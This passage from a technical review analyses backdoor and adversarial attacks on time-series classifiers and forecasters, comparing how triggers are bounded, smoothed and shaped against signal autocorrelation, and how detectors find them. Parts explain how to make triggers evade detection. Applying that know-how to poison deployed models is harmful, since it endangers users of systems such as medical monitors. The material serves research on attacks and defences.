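TSBA has better evidence of a real backdoor. When the victim trained a new network on poisoned data and the generator could no longer adapt, Jiang and colleagues still found an average ASR of 81.6%. The triggers therefore didn't work only on the weights they were fitted to, but they could still be adversarial examples that carried over to new networks. On PowerCons, the ASR in this setting was 76% to 79%, while Baronov and colleagues changed up to 74% of predictions on the same dataset without any poisoning. This comparison is rough because they attacked the same classifier that had trained the generator,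 used different architectures and moved every value by the full bound.

The universal generator provides stronger evidence. It was not trained on the test datasets and received no information about the target class, so it could not tailor its changes to make a series look like the attacker's class. Yet its ASR was about 76% for both convolutional classifiers on ArabicDigits, which has ten classes, and at least 68% in every combination of dataset and classifier. Some perturbations do push most inputs into a single class, but that class is extremely unlikely to be the attacker's on all 13 datasets, so the victim classifiers must have learned the link between trigger and class from the poisoned data.

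No comparable argument exists for FreqBack or PGD. Poisoning probably adds to their ASR, as it does for PGD on images, but no published result shows how much. Repeating the search on the clean networks would measure this and would take little compute, since Huang and colleagues had already trained those networks and FreqBack usually optimises a trigger in less than a tenth of a second per series.

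### Why the difference matters

An attacker may not care whether a trigger works as a backdoor or as an adversarial example. Someone who alters a heart trace to get a false diagnosis only needs the wrong output, so a 90% ASR is equally useful for that purpose either way.

The difference still affects whether poisoning is worthwhile. FreqBack's attacker has the trained network and can compute its gradients, which is all an adversarial attack requires. If that attack already succeeds 60% of the time, poisoning raises the success rate by another 30 percentage points but risks discovery and some loss of clean accuracy. A backdoor with a fixed trigger or a trained generator has the further advantage that the attacker can use it without access to the network.

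A defender needs to know whether a model has a backdoor or an adversarial weakness because the fixes differ. Discarding a suspicious model and retraining on trusted data removes a backdoor, but the new network will probably have the same kind of adversarial weaknesses. Reducing those requires other measures, such as training on perturbed series with their true labels. Finding a trigger that works also doesn't prove that the supplier tampered with the model.

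This difficulty affects Neural Cleanse, a common test for backdoors, which searches for a small change that sends every input to one class and treats an unusually small change as a sign of a backdoor. *Pick your Poison* (2023) describes cases on two image datasets in which the search found highly successful triggers even for classes without a backdoor, and notes that the search minimises the same loss as one for universal adversarial perturbations. *Backdoor Smoothing* (2020) generated such triggers for every class on both clean and backdoored image networks, and all of them worked perfectly on images not used in the search.

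Huang and colleagues loosened Neural Cleanse's thresholds because triggers for time series were hard to recover. They report no results for unpoisoned networks, so the rate of false alarms is unknown. They also adapted the defence to FreqBack by guiding the search with the frequencies the network is sensitive to, then trained the networks to ignore the triggers it recovered. FreqBack's ASR against the TCN on RacketSports was still 100% afterwards, with 90.2% clean accuracy. They conclude that the backdoor is hard to remove. But if they computed new triggers after the repair, the defence may have removed the backdoor and left only an ordinary vulnerability to adversarial examples.

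Testing whether a perturbation made for one input also works on others might help distinguish a backdoor from an adversarial example. *TOP* (2021) reports that adversarial perturbations transfer between images more readily in poisoned networks than in clean ones, and uses this to detect poisoned models without examples of the trigger. The same test would be easy to run on time-series classifiers, though it would need clean networks for comparison.

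## What limits on amplitude hide and fail to hide

Attackers usually try to hide a trigger by limiting its size, but a trigger that is small by one measure can be large by another.

### Measures of size

Suppose a trigger changes the n values of a series by p₁, p₂, …, p_n, where n is the number of time steps times the number of channels. The common measures are:

- **Largest change:** the largest |p_t|. The amplitude bound limits this.
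- **Euclidean norm:** the L2 norm used earlier, √(p₁² + … + p_n²).
- **Root mean square (RMS):** the Euclidean norm divided by √n. It measures the typical change per value.
- **Percentage of range:** the largest change or the RMS, divided by the distance between the highest and lowest values of the series.
- **Signal-to-noise ratio:** the mean square of the signal divided by that of the trigger. In decibels (dB) it is 10 log₁₀ of this ratio, and a higher number means a weaker trigger.

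The table gives each measure for the trigger (0, 0, 0, 0.3, −0.3, 0.3, 0, 0) on the rescaled eight-step series used earlier, which has a range of 3.27. In the last column, the series repeats these eight steps 18 times, and the attacker adds the trigger once.

| Measure | 8 steps | 144 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Euclidean norm | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| RMS | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Largest change as a percentage of range | 9.2% | 9.2% |
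| Signal-to-noise ratio | 14.7 dB | 27.3 dB |

The trigger makes the same kink in both series, but the RMS is four times smaller in the longer one because the average includes 141 steps that the trigger doesn't change.

The signal-to-noise ratio also depends on the zero point of the scale. The eight readings had a mean of 10 before rescaling, and calculating the ratio from them gives 27.2 dB for the same trigger, because the constant 10 counts as signal. Subtracting the mean first avoids this.

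### The limits that attackers used

TSBA's triggers may reach 10% of each series' range, but most of their values are smaller. Jiang and colleagues measured the RMS of triggers generated against an FCN, a convolutional network, and found an average of 2.1% of the series' amplitude over 13 datasets. Seven of the eight single-channel datasets average 1.4%, ranging from 0.8% on Earthquakes to 2.1% on Haptics, so the other six, five of them multichannel, must average about 2.9%. The main success rates come from three other networks, so they are for different triggers from the ones whose sizes were measured.

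Jiang and colleagues also report the RMS for the "top 1%" of each series, which ranges from 3.9% to 7.2% on those seven datasets. They conclude that TSBA changes a small part of each series heavily and the rest insignificantly. If the top 1% means the steps that changed most, this fits Earthquakes, where those steps account for more than half of the total squared change, but not Haptics, where they account for about 5% and the trigger is spread out. However, Jiang and colleagues say they sorted by "absolute signal values", which could mean the top 1% are the steps where the signal itself is largest, and larger changes might occur elsewhere.

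Their comparison with power-line noise is also uncertain. They give the noise's size as 10%, almost five times TSBA's RMS of 2.1%, but it is unclear whether the 10% is a peak or an RMS. If it is the peak, the comparison exaggerates the gap, because a sine wave that peaks at 10% has an RMS of only 7.1%. If it is the RMS, the noise was allowed higher peaks than TSBA.

Huang and colleagues do not say how they scaled the data when they limited FGSM and PGD to 0.3. Ding and colleagues use the same limit in their black-box attack and call it widely used, again without giving a scale. Its meaning depends entirely on the scale:

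| Scale of the data | Range | 0.3 as a share of range | TSBA's 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero mean and unit variance (eight-step example) | 3.27 | 9.2% | 0.33 |
| From −1 to 1 | 2 | 15% | 0.20 |
| From 0 to 1 | 1 | 30% | 0.10 |

PGD's limit of 0.3 could be slightly stricter than TSBA's or three times as loose. On unscaled data, its strictness would depend on the unit of measurement. The published settings therefore don't show whether TSBA or PGD was allowed larger perturbations.

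FreqBack penalizes large triggers instead of setting a fixed limit. Its loss includes ten times the sum of two squared Euclidean norms, one for the trigger and one for its Fourier transform, which describes the trigger as a sum of waves. With standard scaling these two norms are proportional, so the second only adds weight to the penalty. The penalty discourages a large total change, but any single value can still change a lot if the gain in effectiveness outweighs the penalty.

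### Why a percentage of range is a poor guide

In a series with a range of 4, a limit of 10% of the range allows changes of 0.4. On a flat stretch where the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05, that is eight times the local noise. If a single faulty reading doubles the range to 8, the limit rises to 0.8, although the flat stretch is no noisier.

The overall RMS can easily be low despite such a change. A trigger that moves 4.4% of the steps by the full 0.4 has an RMS of 2.1% of the range, the same as TSBA's average. If all those steps lie in the flat stretch, they will stand out.

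*Towards undetectable adversarial attack on time series classification* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) shows the problem on a real series, using an iterative version of FGSM that could change the value at each time step by at most 0.1. The signal roughly kept its shape where it swung between 0 and 1, but the change was obvious in a quiet stretch of about 40 time steps, where the altered values moved between −0.1 and 0.1. At almost every time step in that stretch, the local variation was more than five times its original value.

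An amplitude limit can allow even more noticeable changes when a sample has several channels. Suppose one channel records a heart rate between 60 and 100 and another a body temperature between 36 and 37 °C. The range across both channels is 64, so a 10% limit would let the temperature change by 6.4 °C. Rescaling each channel or setting a separate limit for each one solves this. Jiang and colleagues define their limit by the highest and lowest values of a sample and do not specify whether they calculate it per channel.

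Limiting the change to a percentage of each value is no better in general, because the allowed change then depends on where the scale puts zero. *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) uses such a limit for attacks on forecasting models. With a 10% limit, a reading of 20 °C could change by 2 degrees, but the same temperature written as 293 kelvin could change by 29.

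### Why length and channels matter

A limit on the change to each value does little to limit the total change. If an attacker changes each of n values by c, the Euclidean norm of the change is c√n, which grows with the length of the series and the number of channels. The classifier can combine these small changes to recognize the trigger, but a detector can also combine them.

Suppose each of a series' n values contains independent noise with standard deviation σ, and the trigger moves every value by 0.1σ. No single change is noticeable. Someone who knows the pattern can multiply the series by it, value by value, and add up the results. The trigger shifts this total by 0.1√n standard deviations. Without the pattern, one can still add up the squared noise and look for an excess, but the trigger shifts that total by only about 0.01√(n/2) standard deviations.

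| Series | Values | Shift if the pattern is known | Shift if it is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECG5000 | 140 | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| UWave | 945 | 3.1 | 0.2 |
| DuckDuckGeese | 363,150 | 60 | 4.3 |

A shift of three or more is usually easy to detect. A defender who had found the pattern once could easily detect a fixed trigger this small in a long series. A sample-specific trigger would be much harder to detect, but on DuckDuckGeese even a detector without the pattern would pick up the excess if it were given a precise value for the normal noise level. Real noise is often correlated from one step to the next, which changes these numbers.

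Ding and colleagues ran into this problem on UWave. Their adversarial perturbations needed a Euclidean norm below 0.08 to get past an autoencoder-based detector. Changing all 945 values by 0.3 gives a norm of 9.2, more than a hundred times as large. When they restricted the norm, the attack's success rate fell from 48.7% to 18.5%.

They calculate that a norm of 0.08 leaves less than 0.0001 per value, but they divide the norm by the number of values instead of by the square root of that number. The correct figure is about 0.0026. The same error makes concentrating the change look more useful than it is. Changing only one value in 50 raises the allowance for each changed value by a factor of √50, or about seven, to 0.018.

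Concentrating the changes on fewer positions still helped. Ding and colleagues' attack, BlackTreeS, changed at most 100 positions per series. The autoencoder detected 14.3% of its examples on average, compared with 59.8% for PGD and 68.6% for FGSM, and BlackTreeS also succeeded more often than either. Choosing the same number of positions at random raised the detection rate to 49.8% and lowered the success rate from 57.5% to 27.5%.

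A person may react to a change differently from an autoencoder. *TSFool* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2024) changed one pixel of a photograph and one point of a heartbeat recording by 37.72% each. The change was hard to see in the photograph but obvious in the heartbeat. Gu, Zhong and colleagues compare changing one point in a series to changing an entire line of an image. A limit on the number of changed steps therefore needs to be combined with a limit on the size of each change.

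### Limits that adapt to the signal

Work on adversarial examples has produced several alternatives to amplitude limits, but the main backdoor papers use none of them. *Concealed Adversarial attacks on neural networks for sequential data* (2025) argues that limiting a perturbation's Euclidean norm or largest change is not enough for time series, because people and detection models often spot anomalies more easily in time series than in other data.

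The simplest alternative adjusts the limit to how much the signal varies. *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* (2025), which attacks forecasting models, limits the share of time steps changed and multiplies the maximum change per step by the variance of the input. The aim is to treat series of different scales alike, but doubling every reading quadruples the variance, so the allowed change doubles relative to the signal. Multiplying by the standard deviation would avoid this. Both versions would still allow noticeable changes in a flat stretch, because they use one figure for the whole series.

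Kim and colleagues use local variation instead. Their limit at step t is

ε_t = ε · σ_t/σ_max,

where σ_t is the standard deviation over five steps, σ_max is its highest value anywhere in the series and ε is the overall limit. If ε is 0.4, σ_max is 1 and σ_t is 0.05 in the flat stretch, changes there cannot exceed 0.02, which is less than the noise. An outlier now has the opposite effect from before, because it raises σ_max and tightens the limit everywhere else. The window covers step t and the next four, however, so the last flat steps before a sudden spike get a generous allowance that they should not have.

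Kim and colleagues tested their attack, TIA, on 55 datasets against a detector trained to recognise altered series by their irregularity. The detector was right 62% of the time for TIA, 86% for FGSM and 82% for its many-step version; guessing would give 50%. Against a convolutional network protected by such a detector, TIA succeeded 52.9% of the time, FGSM 6.2% and the many-step version 16.2%.

The local limit alone can't explain how well TIA's changes are hidden. TIA also confines them to short intervals where they affect the network most, and in one example it altered only five points. The local limit is a penalty, whereas the overall limit ε is strict. Kim and colleagues chose the penalty's weight separately for each model from 0, 1, 10 and 100, and a weight of zero switches it off.

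Another approach limits how much summary statistics can change, such as the mean and skewness (a measure of how lopsided the values are). *Adversarial Framework with Certified Robustness for Time-Series Domain via Statistical Features* (2022) uses such limits instead of the Euclidean norm. It also calculates certified bounds, which guarantee that the classifier's prediction stays the same as long as the change in a statistic is below its bound. It derives the bounds for other statistics from the bound for the mean.

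Limits on statistics that ignore the order of the values hide a trigger poorly. Swapping the highest and lowest values of the eight-step series leaves its mean, variance and skewness unchanged, but changes two values by the full range. Such limits may help an attacker evade a check on those statistics, but hiding the trigger also requires a limit on the shape.

Dynamic time warping measures the difference that remains between two series after aligning similar shapes in time. To align them, it can match one point in either series to several consecutive points in the other. The series (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1, 0) contain the same spike one step apart. Their Euclidean distance is √2 ≈ 1.41, but their warping distance is zero.

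*Dynamic Time Warping based Adversarial Framework for Time-Series Domain* (2022) proves that a limit on warping distance admits adversarial examples that the same limit on Euclidean distance excludes. This looser limit gives an attacker more options. It suits gestures, which people perform at different speeds, but it could allow a very visible change in a heart trace, where a beat that comes too early is itself a symptom.

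Warping distance can also be used to evaluate an attack afterward. On ECG200, a heartbeat dataset, *TSFool* reports an average distance of 0.64 between its adversarial examples and the originals, compared with 1.17 for PGD. The smaller distance alone doesn't show that a cardiologist would find TSFool's examples harder to spot.

Wang, Du and colleagues also argue that the smallest change is not always the least noticeable. They measure an altered series' distance from the centre of its original class and from the centre of the class the network now predicts, divide each distance by the spread of that class, and take the ratio of the first result to the second. A ratio below one means the series still fits its original class better, so a slightly larger change can be preferable if it gives a lower ratio. But the ratio compares whole series, so it can miss a local kink, and equal-sized changes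 can differ greatly in visibility depending on their shape.

### Rounding, rescaling and overlapping windows

An amplitude limit in the attacker's code constrains the trigger's values only when the code applies it. Sensors and software may alter those values afterwards, and neither Jiang and colleagues nor Huang and colleagues report testing their triggers after such changes.

The eight-step example began as whole-number readings. A trigger of 0.3 in rescaled units equals 0.73 in the original ones. If the attacker alters the signal before the sensor rounds it, the three altered readings change from 12, 10 and 8 to 12.73, 9.27 and 8.73, which the sensor records as 13, 9 and 9. Each reading has moved by 1, or 12.5% of the range, so the trigger exceeds a 10% limit that it met before rounding. With a trigger of 0.2, the sensor rounds all three readings back to the originals and the trigger disappears.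 An attacker who edits the stored data can avoid the rounding, but a value of 12.73 is easy to find in a file of whole numbers. TrojanFlow avoids this problem by rounding to whole bytes.

Rescaling can also break the limit. If software rescales the eight-step series again after the attacker adds the 0.3 trigger, the largest difference from the clean series grows from 0.30 to 0.33, or 10.2% of the range. The five values the attacker did not change also shift, by up to 0.06.

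A live monitor poses another difficulty because it often classifies overlapping windows of the signal. If a 140-step window advances one step at a time, each measurement appears in 140 windows. A sample-specific attack would compute a new trigger for each window, and these triggers would generally require different changes to the same measurement, but someone who tampers with the signal itself can change each measurement only once. *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* therefore requires a single change per time step, shared by every window that contains it.

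## How smoothness and autocorrelation expose a trigger

An amplitude limit applies to each value of a series separately. In most recorded signals, each value is close to the one before it, so even a small change can stand out if it breaks this pattern.

### Autocorrelation and innovations

A simple model of such a signal is

x_t = 0.95 x_{t−1} + e_t.

Each value in the series is 95% of the previous one plus a random term e_t, the innovation, which is unpredictable from earlier values. The correlation is 0.95 between neighbouring values, 0.90 between those two steps apart and 0.60 between those ten steps apart. The series drifts slowly up and down around zero.

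Suppose the series has a variance of 1, like the rescaled series in earlier examples. The previous value accounts for 0.95² = 0.9025 of that variance, which leaves 0.0975 for the innovation, a standard deviation of 0.312. Someone who knows the previous value can therefore predict the next one with a typical error of about 0.31, compared with about 1 from the overall spread alone, and can judge a suspicious change against that smaller figure.

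### Two triggers of the same size

Suppose an attacker adds one of two triggers to 100 steps of this series. The alternating trigger is (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1, …), and the constant trigger is (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, …). They have the same largest change and RMS, and both have an L2 norm of 1.

A defender who knows both the model and the trigger wants to tell whether a series contains it. The first step is to subtract the predicted value from each actual one:

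r_t = x_t − 0.95 x_{t−1}.

In a clean series, this residual is just the innovation e_t. In a triggered series it is e_t + q_t, where

q_t = p_t − 0.95 p_{t−1}.

The subtraction nearly doubles the alternating trigger, so q_t has magnitude 0.1 + 0.095 = 0.195 and alternating signs. It almost removes the constant trigger, leaving q_t = 0.1 − 0.095 = 0.005.

The defender then multiplies each residual by the q_t expected at that step and adds up the results, just as one would with the trigger itself in independent noise. The separation is the distance between the average totals for clean and triggered series, in standard deviations. Its square is

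p₁² + (q₂² + q₃² + … + q₁₀₀²)/0.0975.

The first value has no predecessor, so the defender can only compare it with the overall variance of 1.

- For the alternating trigger, this is 0.01 + 99 × 0.39 = 38.6, a separation of 6.2.
- For the constant trigger, it is 0.01 + 99 × 0.000256 = 0.035, a separation of 0.19.
- If the values of the series were independent, each step would contribute 0.01 for either trigger, and the separation would be 1.0.

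The general formula is √(p′S⁻¹p), where S is the covariance matrix of the series. In this model, the entry of S for steps i and j is 0.95^|i − j|.

With a threshold halfway between the two averages, the defender would classify 99.9% of series correctly for the alternating trigger and 54% for the constant one, barely better than guessing. The constant trigger is hard to detect because the series drifts. The average of 100 clean steps has a standard deviation of 0.56, much larger than the trigger's shift of 0.1.

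The calculation assumes Gaussian data, a correct model and a defender who knows the trigger's exact shape and position. Real signals often violate the first two assumptions; a heart signal, for example, is much more predictable between beats than during them. The third is reasonable for a fixed trigger that the defender has already found. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can still check whether the residuals are too large. The alternating trigger raises the sum of squared residuals by 39%, or about 2.7 standard deviations, while the constant trigger raises it by less than 0.03%, which is too little to detect.

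### What hides the trigger also hides it from the classifier

A trigger is hardest to detect at the frequencies where the signal already varies most, which in this model are the low ones. A trigger wave that takes more than about 20 steps per cycle is harder to detect than it would be in independent noise, and a faster wave is easier to detect.

Distinguishing triggered series from clean ones is as hard for a backdoored classifier as it is for the defender. If clean series from other classes follow the model, a fixed trigger needs a separation of at least 3.3 for any classifier to output the target class for 95% of triggered series and at most 5% of those clean series. The constant trigger would need a size of 1.75 to reach this separation, far more than most amplitude limits allow, while the alternating trigger would need only 0.053.

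The attacker has an advantage because the classifier learns the pattern during training, while the defender may never see it. At a size of 0.053, the alternating trigger raises the squared residuals by only 11%, or 0.8 standard deviations, so a defender who doesn't know the pattern would probably miss it. A sample-specific trigger can also avoid the minimum separation, for instance by pushing a series that is already close to the class boundary just across it.

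The classifier may not respond to the frequencies that hide a trigger. The best-hidden trigger in the example is a constant shift, which rescaling removes, so it might never reach the network. Slow triggers may also work poorly on convolutional networks, which Huang and colleagues found to be sensitive to faster changes.

Some signals reverse the advantage. If the coefficient in the model is −0.95, the series flips sign at almost every step, and the two separations swap. A more common case is a sensor with a known baseline, such as one that reads zero at rest. If a 40-step stretch should sit at zero, with independent noise of standard deviation 0.05, a constant shift of 0.1 moves its average by about 13 standard deviations, and a person would see the line running above zero. An alternating trigger of the same size leaves the average unchanged.

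### The dispute over slow and rapid changes

Researchers disagree about which changes people notice. Jiang and colleagues describe TSBA's triggers as very smooth and more natural than the sawtooth left by power-line noise. Pialla, Ismail Fawaz and colleagues take the same side in *Time series adversarial attacks* (2023). They compared attacks on one series from Beef, a dataset of light spectra from meat, and judged that only their smooth method, SGM, left no visible change, even though its perturbation had the largest L2 norm. *SWAP* (2023) likewise describes the sawtooth perturbations of gradient attacks as very sharp peaks in the series.

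Gu, Zhong and colleagues argue that rapid oscillations look like ordinary noise, while slow components such as level shifts and square waves are easy to notice. Their attack, SFAttack, uses the discrete cosine transform to write the perturbation as a sum of waves. It removes the slowest quarter of these waves, leaving only those that complete a cycle in eight time steps or fewer, and scales them up to restore the original L2 norm.

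The two sides are partly describing different shapes. FGSM and its iterative version, BIM, use only the sign of the gradient. If the sign flips at every time step, the result is a sawtooth, as in the plots by Pialla and colleagues. If the sign stays the same for several time steps at a stretch, the result is a square wave, as in the plot by Gu, Zhong and colleagues. A square wave changes level less often than a sawtooth, but just as abruptly.

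The worked example shows how much the jumps matter. Every trigger in the table has an L2 norm of 1, and the defender knows the pattern.

| Trigger over 100 steps | Separation in the model | Separation in independent noise |
|---|---|---|
| Constant shift of 0.1 | 0.19 | 1.0 |
| Sine wave, 20 steps per cycle | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Square wave of ±0.1, 20 steps per cycle | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| Single spike of 1.0 | 4.4 | 1.0 |
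| Alternating ±0.1 | 6.2 | 1.0 |

The square wave is almost twice as detectable as the sine wave with the same cycle, and its nine jumps account for 99% of its squared separation. Removing the jumps would leave gradual variation that is hard to detect. SFAttack's filter instead removes the gradual variation and keeps rapid changes. Even the slowest wave that passes the filter would have a separation of about 2.4 here.

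The signals also differ. Jiang and colleagues show their triggers on a BirdChicken series, which traces an animal's outline, and the spectra in Beef are also smooth. Any rapid wobble stands out on curves like these. Gu, Zhong and colleagues included speech sounds in their tests, and a rapid perturbation could pass for part of a speech recording. However, their example plot shows a heartbeat, so the choice of signal can't fully explain the disagreement.

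There is little evidence about how observers perceive these perturbations. Pialla and colleagues judged their own plots. Gu, Zhong and colleagues took their filter from research on images and measured its benefit by the size of the perturbation's slow components, which the filter reduces by design. Removing the filter in a test on heartbeats raised this measure from 2.41 to 5.39 but hardly changed the success rate. They also claim to prove that FGSM produces more slow change than FGM, which uses the gradient's values instead of their signs. In their results, however, FGM had the higher measure in six of nine combinations of dataset and classifier, although the perturbations differed in overall size.

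The way researchers plot a perturbation may also influence how noticeable they judge it to be. Jiang and colleagues and Pialla and colleagues plot the original series alongside the altered one, which makes a slow shift visible as a gap between the two lines. A victim who sees only the altered series has nothing to compare it with, although a sawtooth is visible even without the comparison.

Pialla and colleagues also trained a small convolutional network for each of the 128 UCR datasets to tell original series from perturbed ones. The networks were right 62.0% of the time for BIM and 54.5% for SGM, compared with 50% for guessing. The smoothness penalty explains only part of the gap between BIM and SGM, because accuracy was already down to 56.5% for GM, which is SGM without the penalty.

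Smooth triggers seem safer for the attacker when the signal is smooth and has no known baseline. Rapid triggers are easier to justify when the recording already contains rapid noise. None of these studies showed independent viewers the altered series without the originals, so the claims about human perception remain untested.

### How attackers make triggers smooth

TSBA relies on its convolutional generator, whose structure encourages smooth triggers but doesn't guarantee them. On RacketSports, Huang and colleagues found that TSBA's triggers against BiRNN contained mostly medium and fast changes, which is hard to reconcile with the smooth curves that Jiang and colleagues plotted. But the two papers used different data and networks, and Huang and colleagues measured the triggers in the random-label setting, where TSBA does not work.

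A more direct method is to average each trigger value with its neighbours, using a set of weights called a smoothing kernel. With weights of ¼, ½ and ¼, the trigger (0, 0.3, −0.3, 0.3, 0) becomes (0.075, 0.075, 0, 0.075, 0.075). This removes the zigzag, but also much of what the attacker designed. An attacker who plans to smooth a trigger should therefore do so at every optimisation step, so that the search can compensate for the loss.

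Defenders can also smooth the input, and the same kernel removes the alternating trigger except at its two ends but leaves the constant one unchanged. *Correlation Analysis of Adversarial Attack in Time Series Classification* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024) reports that Gaussian filtering, which averages over a bell-shaped window, significantly lowered the success rate of adversarial attacks, as did adding noise. A smooth trigger is therefore more likely to survive preprocessing.

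SGM uses a difference penalty. For a series x and a perturbation r, it minimises

−μ · D(f(x), f(x + r)) + α · (L2 norm of r) + λ(|r₁ − r₂| + |r₂ − r₃| + …),

where D measures how far the perturbation moves the classifier's probabilities. Pialla and colleagues set all three weights to 1. The last term, known as a fused lasso, charges for every change between neighbouring values.

This penalty discourages sawteeth but does little to prevent a few sharp level shifts, which Gu, Zhong and colleagues consider easy to see. A single jump of 0.2 adds as much to the penalty as a ramp that rises by 0.02 at each of ten steps. With squared differences, the penalty would be 0.04 for the jump and 0.004 for the ramp, so optimisation would favour the ramp.

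To compare the attacks, Pialla and colleagues measured smoothness with the average of

(x_{t−1} − 2x_t + x_{t+1})².

On this measure of smoothness, a straight line scores zero and sharper kinks score higher. Series generated by SGM had the best average rank across the UCR archive, and those generated by BIM had the worst.

The smoothness penalty made the attack less effective. GM, which has no such penalty, had a higher success rate than SGM on almost every dataset. Pialla and colleagues varied the penalty's weight, λ, on two datasets, and increasing it lowered the success rate on both. They found SGM especially weak on smooth series and on datasets with clearly distinct classes. A sawtooth would also be easiest to see on smooth series, so the attacker loses the most success where smoothness is most needed.

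A smooth perturbation may also change the true class of a series. Pialla and colleagues checked this by assigning each perturbed series the class of its nearest neighbour under dynamic time warping. On most of the roughly 20 datasets they tested, the class usually stayed the same. On three, every perturbed series got the same class, so the perturbation may have changed the true class as well as fooling the network.

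The worked example suggests a way to choose between a penalty on size and one on differences. An attacker could minimise the sum of

(p_t − φp_{t−1})²,

where φ is the correlation between neighbouring values of the signal. If φ is 0, this is an ordinary penalty on size. If φ is close to 1, it is nearly a penalty on squared differences. The right amount of smoothing therefore depends on the signal, and none of the attacks described here adjusts for it. Reducing this sum would also make a fixed trigger harder for the classifier to learn, so the attacker would still have to balance it against the attack loss.

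### BackTime's amplitude and shape terms

*BACKTIME* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack on forecasting models, but the attack's two stealth terms could be used against classifiers. The attacker overwrites four time steps in some of the channels. Each new value is the last untouched value plus an offset from a trigger generator. This avoids a large jump where the trigger begins, but erases the signal's own movement over those four steps.

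The first stealth term limits the offsets. If ĝ is the generator's raw output and Δ the largest change allowed, the offset is

g = Δ · tanh(ĝ).

g stays between −Δ and Δ however large ĝ becomes. Lin and colleagues added this bound because the generator kept making larger triggers and a penalty on size was hard to tune. They suspect that forecasting models learn large deviations more easily, which would push the generator toward conspicuous triggers.

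The second term penalises the absolute value of the sum g₁ + g₂ + g₃ + g₄, averaged over the attacked channels. To bring the sum close to zero, the generator has to balance positive offsets with negative ones. Lin and colleagues reason that a trigger should fluctuate rapidly because real series do. The term only discourages a net shift and includes no comparison between the trigger and the data, although they say it makes the trigger's frequencies closely match those of normal data.

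Adding some four-step triggers to the middle of the example series shows what this term misses. The defender again knows the pattern.

| Trigger | Sum | Separation |
|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.4 | 0.44 |
| (0.1, 0.1, −0.1, −0.1) | 0 | 0.77 |
| (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1) | 0 | 1.17 |

The penalty rejects the trigger that is hardest to detect and scores the other two equally well. The order of detectability could be different in signals with strong rapid fluctuations, and the traffic data that Lin and colleagues used may contain such signals. The penalty is computed the same way for every signal, so it can't account for these differences.

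TDBA, a later forecasting attack, replaces tanh with softsign, ĝ/(1 + |ĝ|). *Beyond Immediate Activation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) says this gives smoother output values and better stealth. Softsign approaches its limits more gradually than tanh, so a raw output of 1 becomes 0.50 instead of 0.76. But it acts on each value separately, so if the raw outputs alternate between 1 and −1, the trigger still alternates, with a smaller amplitude. TDBA also replaces the zero-sum term with a penalty on the trigger's squared L2 norm, which likewise ignores the order of the values.

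### Detectors based on entropy, residuals and spectra

The best evidence that irregularity exposes a perturbation comes from the detector Kim and colleagues used to test TIA. The detector uses two measures of how orderly a series is.

Sample entropy compares short windows of the series with one another. Two windows match if they differ by less than 0.2 standard deviations at every step. Let B be the number of matching pairs of windows with w steps, and A the number of pairs that still match when each window has w + 1 steps. Then

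sample entropy = −log(A/B).

In a smooth series, windows that match usually still match when extended by one step, so the entropy is close to zero. Kim and colleagues report an entropy of 0.08 for one series, which means that about 92% of matching windows still matched after the extension. After a BIM attack, the entropy rose to 0.30 and the share fell to about 74%.

The other measure, detrended fluctuation, starts with a running total of each value's deviation from the mean. It divides this running total into windows, fits a straight line in each and calculates the RMS distance from the lines. BIM raised the detrended fluctuation from 0.08 to 0.11 on the same series.

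Kim and colleagues calculated both measures with windows of three, five, seven and nine steps, then trained a classifier to separate original series from perturbed ones. The table gives the lowest and highest detection rates across three target networks.

| Dataset | FGSM | BIM | TIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| OliveOil | 98–100% | 100% | 75–82% |
| StarLightCurves | 99–100% | 99–100% | 79–90% |
| ECG5000 | 72–86% | 72–85% | 51–57% |
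| ShapeletSim | 56–61% | 56–64% | 50–53% |
| PigArtPressure | 51–53% | 51–53% | 50% |

The pattern mostly fits the worked example. OliveOil contains smooth light spectra, and StarLightCurves tracks the brightness of stars. Small rapid changes are easy to detect in both, and even TIA, which adapts to local variation, is often detected. ShapeletSim consists of random noise with a short shape inserted, so a perturbation has little order to disturb. PigArtPressure fits less well because it records arterial blood pressure, which is far from random noise.

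An attack that concentrates its changes on a few time steps can still be detected. On the series described above, the SparseFool attack changed only four of 128 steps and left the sample entropy at 0.08. But its changes were so large that detrended fluctuation rose to 0.12, and the detector caught it. Across five datasets, the detector averaged 89% accuracy on SparseFool, compared with 92% on BIM and 62% on TIA.

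These results are for adversarial examples, and backdoor triggers might be easier or harder to detect. The classifier also learned from labelled examples of each attack, which a defender facing an unknown trigger would not have. According to Kim and colleagues, an earlier version of the detector, a one-class classifier, reached up to 97% accuracy on several UCR datasets.

BackTime, by Lin and colleagues, has the closest test of prediction residuals for backdoor triggers. It tests two anomaly detectors. GDN predicts each channel from the recent values of related channels and flags large errors, while USAD flags stretches that an autoencoder reconstructs badly. BackTime reports the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen altered point higher than an untouched one, so an AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

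GDN and USAD mostly failed to detect BackTime's triggers. GDN's AUC was between 0.53 and 0.54 on four datasets and somewhat better, at 0.65, on the fifth, which contains weather measurements. USAD's was between 0.50 and 0.54 on all five. Neither method tests for a particular pattern, so a defender who had recovered the trigger could probably do better.

Liu and colleagues' tests don't establish that TDBA is harder to detect than BackTime. On three traffic datasets, they report USAD AUCs of 0.53 to 0.57 for BackTime and 0.49 to 0.53 for the two versions of TDBA. But on one of those datasets, BackTime scored 0.57 in their test and 0.52 in the original BackTime paper, a gap comparable to the differences between the attacks.

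A defender can also look for a trigger in the spectrum, which shows how much of a signal's variation occurs at each frequency. Jiang and colleagues plotted spectra before and after adding TSBA's triggers for one series from ECG5000 and one from Earthquakes, and found the differences imperceptible. But a large relative change can be hard to see on such plots. In the worked example, the clean signal's power is about 39 at the lowest frequencies and 0.026 at the highest. The alternating trigger adds 1.0 at the highest frequency, or 39 times the normal level there. On a chart tall enough to show the power at the lowest frequencies, this increase would take up less than 3% of the height.

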